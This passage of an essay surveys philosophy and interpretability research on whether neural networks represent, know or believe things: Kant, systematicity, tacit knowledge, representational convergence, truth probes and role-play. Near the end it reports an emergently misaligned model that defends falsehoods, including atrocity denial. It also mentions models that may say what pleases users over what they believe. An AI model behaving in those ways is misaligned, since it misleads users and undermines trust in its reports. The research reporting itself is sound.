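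Evans wrote a program that works this way. It takes a sequence of unlabeled sensor readings and searches for a symbolic theory that explains the sequence and meets the unity conditions. He reports that it finds theories that people can read from very little data, and he credits the unity conditions for this.

A network would have the structure Kant described if it represented lasting objects, their changing attributes and the laws connecting them, and combined all of these into one consistent world. Evans thinks that predicting the next sensor reading may be part of making sense of the world but is not enough on its own. By that standard, a language model's skill at predicting the next token isn't enough to show that it has this structure. The edits to Gemma showed that the model uses a representation of a state to work out that state's capital. This is a small part of what Kant would require,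 and it doesn't show whether the model combines such representations into one consistent world.

Evans also stresses that Kant's question differs from the usual one in epistemology, which is what else a belief needs to be knowledge. Kant asked what it takes to have a thought about an object at all, true or false. So a network that met Kant's conditions could still be wrong about nearly everything.

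Not everyone accepts this use of Kant. In a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Tobias Schlicht lists problems with reading Kant as a functionalist, someone who defines mental states by what they do rather than by what they consist of. He cites Henry Allison's objection that cognition, for Kant, is more than elaborate information processing because it is self-conscious. Kant calls this self-consciousness "apperception", and if Allison is right, the Apperception Engine lacks it.

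### Why every learner needs a bias

Evans describes the unity conditions as a strong inductive bias. A learner's inductive bias is everything that determines which solution it reaches, apart from the data. Like Kant's categories, it comes from the learner, and there is a simple argument that every learner has to contribute something.

Suppose there are only three mushrooms, A, B and C, and each is either edible or not. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. A learner finds out whether A and B are edible and has to guess whether C is. One learner always guesses that C is like A, and another always guesses that C is edible.

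| Edible? (A, B, C) | Guess: C is like A | Guess: C is edible |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | right |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | wrong |
| yes, no, yes | right | right |
| yes, no, no | wrong | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | wrong | right |
| no, yes, no | right | wrong |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right |
| no, no, no | right | wrong |

Both learners are right in four of the eight possibilities, and no other learner could do better. Once A and B are labelled, two possibilities remain, one for each label C could have, so any guess about C is right in one and wrong in the other. This is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning. Averaged over all possible functions, every learner is right about unseen cases half the time.

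The average gives every possibility the same weight, but in the actual world some possibilities are more likely than others. Mushrooms that look alike usually are alike, so a learner that assumes this will beat one that guesses at random. But the learner can't get this assumption from the labels on A and B. It might have learned it from other mushrooms, but that leaves the question of how it generalised from those.

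People rely on such assumptions all the time. In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) repeat an example in which someone points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "rabbit ear" or "rabbit whisker". Human learners favour meanings that pick out whole objects, so they don't have to rule out the others one by one.

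Kant was right that a learner can't get everything from its data, but the comparison with his categories goes no further. He thought the categories were necessary and universal, so any being that perceives things in space and time and thinks about them with concepts must have them, whatever its senses deliver. A network's biases are contingent. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small filters all over a picture, so it treats a shape in the corner much like the same shape in the middle. A transformer, the design behind Gemma, has no built-in way to represent order, so engineers add a signal that marks each token's position. These features look a little like Kant's forms of space and time, but an engineer can leave them out and the network will still run, though usually less well.

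A network can also acquire its biases by learning. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, tested how far this can go. They compared convolutional networks and transformers with plain multilayer perceptrons and with LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. Besides the usual random starting weights, the researchers tried weights found by meta-learning, which searches for a starting point from which a network can pick up new tasks quickly. If θ stands for the initial weights and α for the sizes and directions of the steps, the method looks for values that minimise

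average over tasks of L_test(θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ))

The expression in brackets gives the weights after one training step on a few examples of a task, and L_test is the remaining error on other examples of the same task. The team meta-trained 430 models in all.

In one task, the networks had to recognise characters from alphabets that were not in their training data. Each test had 20 characters, with five examples of each, so guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time.

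| Architecture | Random start, 200 training steps | Meta-learned start, 1 training step |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% |

With random initial weights, the convolutional network was about six times as accurate as the transformer, but meta-learning nearly eliminated the difference. In another task, the networks saw five labelled objects and had to infer a concept such as "red and small". Accuracy across architectures and input formats ranged from 63.5 to 73.4 per cent with random initial weights, and from 82.3 to 85.8 per cent with meta-learned ones. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights. However, their method also learned the training steps, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the initial weights.

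Architecture mattered more when the new tasks were unlike the old ones. After meta-training on ancient alphabets only, the transformer's accuracy fell to 55.4 per cent, while the convolutional network's was 89.8 per cent. In a third task, the networks had to learn remainder functions, such as the remainder after dividing by 7, from noisy examples. Every design failed on unfamiliar divisors. The mean squared error was below 0.3 for the divisors used in training, which went up to 20, but above 50 for divisors from 21 to 40. One LSTM kept fitting curves like those from its training, although the data points clearly supported a different one. A learned bias can override the evidence, as Jill's belief about Jack overrode the look on his face.

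Meta-learning has biases of its own, in the architecture, the training rule and the choice of practice tasks, and the mushroom argument shows why it must. A defender of Kant could cite these biases, but they support only the claim that some structure must come before learning. Kant wanted to show that this structure had to be space, time and his list of categories.

### The language of thought

Kant's requirement concerns what a mind can think about. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, were concerned with how its thoughts are related to one another. They were attacking connectionism, the theory that the mind is a neural network. Their main argument runs as follows:

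1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so the way minds work must explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts, and that the parts keep their meanings from one thought to the other.
4. The representations in a neural network do not have parts of this kind.
5. So the mind is not a neural network, except in the sense that a network might be the hardware on which a system of symbols runs.

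If the first premise were false, native speakers could be like a tourist with a phrase book, who might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that most animals are systematic too. They were willing to bet that if you can teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you can also teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

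Parts need stable meanings because inferences depend on them. "It is a brown cow" implies "it is brown" because "brown" means the same thing in both. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't reveal that "the man kicked the bucket" means he died.

A little arithmetic shows why networks seemed unable to do this. Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding up vectors (lists of numbers) for its words, with **j** for John, **l** for loves and **g** for the girl. Then

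**j** + **l** + **g** = **g** + **l** + **j**

and the network can't tell who loves whom. It could have one unit for John as the lover and another for John as the beloved. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this and replied that nothing would then connect the two units, so a network could easily have one without the other.

But a network can also keep a single vector for John and transform it according to his role. If the matrix A marks the lover and B the beloved, the two thoughts become

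A**j** + B**g** and A**g** + B**j**

and any network that can form one from these ingredients has everything it needs to form the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn might have answered that such a network merely implements a language of thought. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists, who must either leave systematicity unexplained or explain it by building a language of thought out of units and weights. That is a problem for someone who wants an alternative to the language of thought. It is no problem for someone who wants to know whether a network can think or know, since a network that implemented a language of thought would have the structure that the argument calls for.

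The third premise also has a weakness. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kenneth Aizawa showed that a language of thought does not guarantee systematicity either. A symbol system could have a rule that produces "John loves the girl" but none that allows "the girl" to come first. Reusable parts make systematic thought possible, but something else has to ensure that the system can combine them in every permitted way.

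Neural networks can do much more than they could in 1988. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) cites language models that produce sentences new in wording and structure, and small meta-trained networks that infer and combine rules much as people do. It adds that people take shortcuts and are less systematic than a symbol system would be, and that meta-trained networks match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. If so, the first premise, that human thought is systematic, needs to be weakened before it is used as a standard for networks.

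*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), however, argues that networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) retested the best-known meta-trained network, by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, and found that it struggled to learn rules even slightly different from those in its training data. Bencomo and colleagues found the same weakness with unfamiliar divisors. Goodale and Mascarenhas's result is good evidence against Lake and Baroni's network as an explanation of human systematicity, but weaker evidence about large language models, which have much broader training.

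Most of these tests measure behaviour, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion was about representations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes the two. A network might pass every test because it has seen enough examples, or it might have reusable parts and still make mistakes when combining them.

Tenenbaum and McCoy looked for the structure itself. They meta-trained transformers to learn simple functions quickly, each of which produces an alternating sequence of two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, transformers with random starting weights scored 0.062 after five batches of 100 examples, and meta-trained ones scored 1.00 after a single batch. The researchers then treated all the weights of an adapted network as one long vector and did arithmetic with it:

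W = θ[1, 5] + θ[2, 6] − θ[2, 5]

θ[1, 5] is the weight vector of a network that has learned to alternate 1 and 5. If the two numbers contribute separately to the weights, the 2s and 5s in θ[1, 5] − θ[2, 5] + θ[2, 6] should cancel and leave a network that alternates 1 and 6. The resulting network did alternate 1 and 6, with no training on that sequence. Such analogies were much less robust in networks without meta-training.

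Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked this kind of recombination, but here it relates whole networks to one another and doesn't show that any one network has thoughts with parts. The experiment on Gemma comes closer to showing that. Replacing the model's internal representation of one state with that of another usually produced the second state's capital, so the model must apply much the same procedure to whichever state is represented. This shows a reusable part in one role, but nobody swapped the roles themselves, as the example of John and the girl requires. Gemma's many wrong answers about other cities also suggest that it often fails to combine the parts.

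### Tacit knowledge

Most English speakers can tell that "the cats is asleep" is wrong, including many who could not state the rule. Linguists and philosophers say they have tacit knowledge of it. W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, and asked what makes it true that a speaker follows one of them when the speaker can't state any. Neural networks raise the same problem. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour fits both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slit pupils do.

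Davies answered Quine by looking at causes. Budding explains his account with a network that completes sentences about sights in Paris and Berlin. It completes both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". The network might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might use a single component for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and a different one for the Brandenburg Gate. Davies called the second arrangement causally systematic, because the causes inside the network follow the same pattern as the meanings of its inputs and outputs. On his account, only a causally systematic network has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

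Davies set two further conditions. First, the inputs and outputs must have meanings, as the sentences in a language model's prompts and answers do, at least by convention. Second, the inputs that belong together must share a physical property that sends them to the same component. He called this property syntactic structure, though it has nothing to do with grammar.

Interventions can distinguish a network that uses one component for every question about the Eiffel Tower from one that has memorised its sentences one by one. If the network uses one component, altering it should change all those answers but not the answers about the Brandenburg Gate. If the network has memorised its sentences, altering a stored answer should affect only that sentence.

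Inspecting a network's internal structure can provide evidence about whether it will keep giving right answers. On Davies's account, that structure is also part of knowing the rule, so even if two networks gave the same answers to every possible question, only one of them might know where the Eiffel Tower is.

Davies himself thought neural networks could not qualify. In the networks he had in mind, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs need not share any property that would send them to the same component. Budding replies that a language model does not need an identical property. Its embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, places words with similar meanings close together, and she argues that this closeness can replace the shared property.

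Closeness between vectors is not enough. "Texas" and "Oklahoma" presumably have similar vectors too, since people write similar things about them, but a model that sent both to the same component would give them the same capital. The model has to distinguish nearby vectors as well as group them, and only causal evidence can show whether it does.

Budding takes this evidence from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They first used causal tracing, which corrupts a model's activations until it no longer gives the right answer, then restores them piece by piece to see which ones recover it. This pointed to MLP steps in the middle layers. They then changed the weights of one such step so that "Eiffel Tower" would retrieve "Rome" instead of "Paris". The model also gave the new location in response to paraphrased prompts, and most unrelated facts were unchanged. This is roughly what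 Davies's account predicts for a causally systematic network. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, partly because it comes from GPT-J, an early language model.

She also reports a serious complication from 2023, when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work and found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well as edits at the place causal tracing had picked out. If an edit spreads to paraphrases, they share a route from that point onwards, but the original fact may have been stored elsewhere. Models may also store a fact in several layers, and the same units may serve several unrelated facts, in which case there might be no single component of the kind Davies described.

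Budding sets aside the question of whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. One reason for doubt is that Davies's conditions describe how a system holds information, and that information could be false. After the editing experiment, the model satisfies the conditions for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" about as well as it had satisfied them for Paris, but nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, because it is false. Some philosophers also deny that tacit states are beliefs, since people use them only for narrow purposes such as forming sentences and often don't know they have them.

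### Whether different networks converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suggest that much of a network's structure comes from the world, whereas Kant, Fodor and Pylyshyn, and Davies all looked for structure in the knower. They claim that networks with different designs, data and training objectives are converging on one way of representing things, a statistical model of the reality behind all their data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and larger networks are supposed to be getting better at recovering the reality behind them. Huh and colleagues compare this to convergent realism, the view that the sciences are converging on the truth.

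If different networks agree because they have the world in common, people have less reason to worry that a network's biases will give it a private picture of the world. The argument resembles the case for trusting several witnesses who tell the same story. The networks differ in many ways, so the world they share is the best explanation of their agreement.

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking which items each one treats as similar. For a picture of Austin, for example, they might find the ten pictures whose vectors are nearest to it in a vision model. They then find the ten pictures whose captions are nearest to Austin's caption in a language model. If four pictures appear in both lists, the overlap is 4/10, and the score is the average overlap across all items. This works even when the two networks have vectors of different lengths.

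Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar internal representations than the weak ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models, although most of the vision models had learned without any text. Huh and colleagues argue that this is to be expected because each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, leaving fewer options for a network that can do many tasks. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to reach the best representation. They acknowledge that the representations of networks trained on different kinds of input may never match completely, since touch, for example, can convey a thing's shape but not its colour.

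*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but also asks how much of the similarity comes from the data used to compare the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of it comes from the measurements. Many measures compare the arrangement of all the items and give even unrelated networks a positive score, which grows roughly as d/n, where d is the length of the vectors and n the number of items. Larger models have longer vectors, so they look more alike on these measures. The nearest-neighbour score has a much smaller chance baseline of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, which is 1 per cent for ten neighbours and 1,001 items.

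Comparing models with many layers can also inflate the reported similarity between them. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. For two models with 34 layers each, that is the highest of 1,156 scores, and the highest of that many chance scores will be well above their average.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items many times, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recalculating the scores each time. They counted a score as agreement only if it was clearly higher than the shuffled scores. After this correction, the trend towards agreement in overall arrangement largely disappeared. The representations in vision and language models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation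 Hypothesis?* (2026) finds, by contrast, that convergence does extend to global relations among items, but that it weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely.

Even real agreement between networks might not come from the world. Witnesses who all read the same newspaper will agree whether or not its story is true, and networks often share both their design and their data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. On a common similarity measure, the trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. The paper concludes that the agreement left after training reflects shared architecture and data. Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates this measure, among others, so some of the 0.864 may be an artefact. But if untrained networks can reach such a score, a high score can't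 be evidence of a shared model of the world.

Other studies also find that design matters. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied networks that learn to predict how a simulated scene will change. Those with transformer-based vision converged, but one with an older convolutional design did not. The study covered only five tasks. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), words that occur in the same contexts clustered together in three of four language models, but synonyms with dissimilar spellings did so in only one. One would expect this result if the models had mostly learned which words people use together.

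Agreement among networks also does not establish what they represent. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, because every horse picture in its training set had one. A hundred networks trained on those pictures might all converge on the watermark, and would then all fail to recognise a horse in a picture without it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic hypothesis has no criterion for what determines a representation's content, and suggests looking at how a system uses the representation in its tasks.

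Testing networks on data from a different source would expose the watermark, and convergence would be stronger evidence if the networks had learned from independent sources. Vision models and language models come closest to that so far, but their sources aren't fully independent, because people chose what to photograph as well as what to write. The convergence that remains after Gröger and colleagues' correction is in which things the networks represent as similar. Two networks could both group Austin, Houston and Dallas together and still differ in which one they represent as the capital of Texas.

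## When an internal state of a model counts as a belief

Even if two networks represent the same things as similar, this does not show which claims either network treats as true. Most definitions of knowledge require belief, and a belief is always that something is so, for example that Austin is the capital of Texas. Representing Austin alone is not enough. To count as a belief, a state inside a network would have to represent a whole claim, and the network would have to treat that claim as true rather than as a guess or a line in a story.

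### From information to belief

A state can carry information about something without being a belief about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and the right background conditions, it is certain to be so. Others require only that the state make it more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey the further conditions philosophers have placed on representation. The state should help cause the system's behaviour and support reasoning of a recognisable kind, its structure should mirror what it represents, and it should have arisen through selection, such as evolution or training. They argue that language models satisfy all of these conditions.

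Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's colour. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet probes could read the contents of each of the board's 64 squares from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers changed the activations for a square from a black disc to a white one, the network produced moves that suited the altered board.

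It took longer to establish what those activations represent. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared probes with a baseline that recorded who had placed each disc but ignored flips. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", the baseline classified 80 per cent of squares correctly, and a linear probe only 74 per cent. With labels relative to the player whose turn it was ("mine", "theirs" and "empty"), a linear probe reached 99 per cent, against 81 per cent for the baseline. The network tracks flips, but it represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent rather than as black or white.

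Othello-GPT only plays from the position it represents, so it is natural to say that it takes that position to be the actual one. But a language model that processes a novel also represents many claims it has no reason to treat as true. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts of killing and of humans could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when a system represents a complete proposition, it could believe it, want it to be true, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument.

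Philosophers disagree about what turns a representation into a belief. Representationalists, such as Fodor and Dretske, hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Dennett, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain what it does, regardless of what is inside it. Activations are therefore direct evidence of belief for a representationalist and at most indirect evidence for an interpretationist.

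Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for representation strong but the evidence for belief inconclusive. Their main worry is that a small change in the prompt can greatly change a model's answers. They consider the replies that each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs, and that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply is risky because anyone who may dismiss an awkward answer as a lie can attribute almost any belief to the model. Chalmers compares cases of shifting answers to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, in which a person has no definite belief either way. A model probably has no stable belief on a question if its answer depends on the wording. Chalmers would say that giving the same wrong answer however people ask suggests a false belief.

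### Keeping a log of a model's attitudes

Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" for the project of explaining a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as belief, desire, intention and credence (degree of belief). These attitudes can be occurrent, meaning active at the time, or dispositional, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that a network's weights would encode its dispositional attitudes and its activations the occurrent ones. If Gemma believes that Austin is the capital of Texas, it still does between conversations, but a probe on its activations can detect the belief only while a prompt makes it active.

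The distinction between occurrent and dispositional beliefs matters for Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong contrary evidence. A network's weights are fixed after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its activations respond to evidence in the prompt, so a model could meet Helton's condition for occurrent beliefs even if its dispositional states fail it.

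Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that takes the computational facts about a network and lists its attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A log could never be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. It would have to be limited to active or important attitudes. Chalmers would also like it to show which attitudes led to which.

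Existing methods fall well short of this. Probes find only what researchers look for, and sparse autoencoders mostly find single concepts rather than whole propositions. In 2024 Feng and colleagues came closer by combining several probes. One identifies names, another identifies countries, and a third determines which name the model has bound to which country. Together they can recover, for example, the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. A list of active concepts would include Greg and Italy but not the connection between them.

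A log also requires a theory of which mechanisms have which contents. Chalmers follows Fodor in calling such theories psychosemantics, and notes that most rely on information, use, or both. On an information-based theory, some neurons in the visual system represent edges because they fire when edges are present. On a use-based theory, a state's content depends on what the state goes on to cause. Information-based theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and a state's use is often compatible with several contents. Researchers can measure information with probes and use with interventions.

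It can be misleading to judge whether an internal state is a belief only by how the model uses it. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could probably do both, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

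To avoid disputes about whether networks have minds, Chalmers also defines "generalised" propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. This definition is useful for predicting what a system will do, but it is too weak for a theory of knowledge, because a belief condition that thermostats satisfy excludes hardly anything. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes over which one is really belief are partly verbal.

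### Whether the facts settle on one interpretation

The idea of thought logging goes back to the 1970s, when David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis was replying to Davidson, whose version of the task, radical interpretation, let the interpreter use only behaviour.

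*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) objects that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit the evidence equally well. No log would then be uniquely correct, and a logging system's output would depend on its designers' choices.

Suppose a model recommends testing a patient for kidney disease. It may assign the disease a probability of only 20 per cent but treat a missed case as five times as bad as a needless test. It would then recommend the test because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. It would make the same recommendation if it assigned a probability of 60 per cent and treated the two mistakes as equally bad. Observing more recommendations helps an interpreter tell these cases apart only if the interpreter can hold either the probability or the relative badness of the mistakes fixed.

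The 2026 abstract offers two solutions, which are to reject the interpretationist view of belief or to add constraints, such as strict standards of rationality, until only one attribution remains. Rejecting interpretationism is easier for networks than for people, because researchers can examine much more of a network than its behaviour. If a model with a credence of 20 per cent differs internally from one with a credence of 60 per cent, an intervention might reveal the difference. But this helps only if one already has a theory of which states are credences, and people who favour different attributions may also hold different theories.

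Some differences between logs would be harmless. Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that a network has one true breakdown into parts, and recommend judging a breakdown by what it helps people to explain, predict and control. Two logs might describe the same state in more and less detail, as "Paris" and "a European capital", without contradicting each other. Logs that give 20 and 60 per cent cannot both be right. But Quine and Davidson raised this problem about human speakers, and if it does not prevent people from having beliefs, it does not prevent networks from having them either.

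### Four criteria and the search for a truth direction

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the state should tend to match the truth, respect the logical relations between claims, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. Accuracy matters even though beliefs can be false, because if a model is mostly right about a subject, a state that is no more common for true claims than for false ones is a poor candidate for what the model believes about it. Herrmann and Levinstein warn against relying on any criterion alone.

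The obvious internal states to test are truth directions, which are directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) review the early work in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Collin Burns and colleagues separated true statements from false ones without using labels, and Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to do the same using labels. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that a probe trained on one set of statements also worked on statements with other topics and sentence structures. In 2024, however, Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements.

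A probe's accuracy means little if the wording gives the answer away. Garg trained a baseline on nothing but short strings of letters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements. On two data sets that compare the sizes of numbers, the baseline was right 97 to 99 per cent of the time, so a probe's success there says almost nothing about the model. On most of the others it was near chance. Garg then looked at what happens when the training statements compare numbers and the test statements are about Spanish–English translations, where wording learned from the numbers is useless. The baseline scored 49 per cent and the published probes 97 per cent. As a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, this is

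(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

The probes had therefore found something that correct comparisons and correct translations have in common. It may not be truth, since people are also more likely to write correct sentences than incorrect ones. Garg also did not test whether the models use what the probes detect.

Poulis and colleagues used negation to test coherence. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always ranked the false statement higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0. In the middle layers, the probes worked on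 both kinds of statement.

A probe would behave like this if the early layers represented whether the city and the country go together, without yet taking account of "not":

| Statement | City and country go together | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes |

A probe that had learned the middle column would be right about the first two statements and wrong about the last two. Poulis and colleagues also compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that does not. At layer 7, the first explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the second about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each explained about 33 per cent, and in the middle layers the second explained more. Someone who looked only at layer 7 would have found a state that is highly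 accurate on affirmative statements but marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, so it is not a belief about where Paris is. The state in the middle layers is a better candidate, though negation is only one of the logical relations that should hold among beliefs.

The same study is evidence against uniformity. Probes could detect truth in early layers for simple facts about cities, but only in much later layers for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and for claims that require counting, such as how many cities in a list of five are in Germany. The probes for simple facts settled into a stable direction in the later layers, while those for sums and counting did so less clearly. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model recalls facts, and fail when it has to compute intermediate results. Instructing the model to judge correctness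 also changed the directions.

How much this matters depends on why beliefs about different subjects should be represented in the same way. One reason is that they combine in reasoning, and it is easier to see how they could if the system marks them all as true in the same way. But there is no obvious reason why a mind must store beliefs about arithmetic and beliefs about cities alike. A model with a separate state for each subject might still have beliefs, though looking for a single truth direction would not be the way to find them.

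Use is harder to establish than it looks. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared directions for reading a concept from activations with directions for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. They studied a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, Σ describes how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. If λ is very large, w is just the difference in averages. As λ shrinks, w gives less weight to whatever varies a lot within the groups.

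Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the averages for true and false statements differ by 2 in both. The first number has a variance of 9 within each group and the second a variance of 1. With λ at zero, w is proportional to (2/9, 2/1), or (1, 9), so a good probe gives little weight to the noisy first number. But to turn a typical false statement's activation into that of a typical true statement, a researcher has to change both numbers by the same amount.

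Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different companies, comparing steering directions at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in averages than those that worked best for probing. The models may still use what probes read, since the two directions may be two views of one representation, as they are in the example. But showing that one direction is accurate and another is effective does not establish that a single state meets both criteria.

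### Playing a part

A language model that plays Charles Darwin will deny knowing anything about DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether such a model also changes what it represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five general characters from past eras. For each character, they prepared 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled the scores of a truth probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

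The researchers also tested the model's behaviour by putting a false claim into its own earlier turn, telling it that many experts disagree, and recording whether it defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. They used prompts, ordinary fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, and Open Character Training, a longer procedure in which the model also learns from a written description of the character's worldview. For comparison, they included a model with emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, had made it behave badly in general.

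| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of falsehoods towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The shift for the misaligned model is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, and its other two figures cover a wider range of falsehoods.)

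As far as these tests show, the model was acting after ordinary fine-tuning: it played its characters fluently but usually withdrew their false claims when challenged, often while staying in character. The misaligned model defended its falsehoods 56 per cent of the time and ordinary truths 35 per cent of the time, so a general refusal to back down does not fully explain its stubbornness.

With Open Character Training, the model's behavior and the probe results support different conclusions. The model defended the character's false beliefs slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods, and it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Yet the probe's reading moved less than half as far. An interpretationist would be inclined to say that the model now believes much of what the character believed. A representationalist could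 say that it mostly does not, or that the probe misses the relevant state.

The probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, and they use "belief" only as shorthand for the probe scores and the behaviour together. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale from false to true after ordinary fine-tuning, which had moved them by only 0.05. They must therefore have scored well above typical falsehoods beforehand, perhaps because they are plausible and many people once asserted them. The probe scores weakly predicted which claims a fine-tuned model would defend. The share of claims defended rose from about 7 per cent at one standard deviation below the average score to 27 per cent at one standard deviation above it.

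### When measures of confidence disagree

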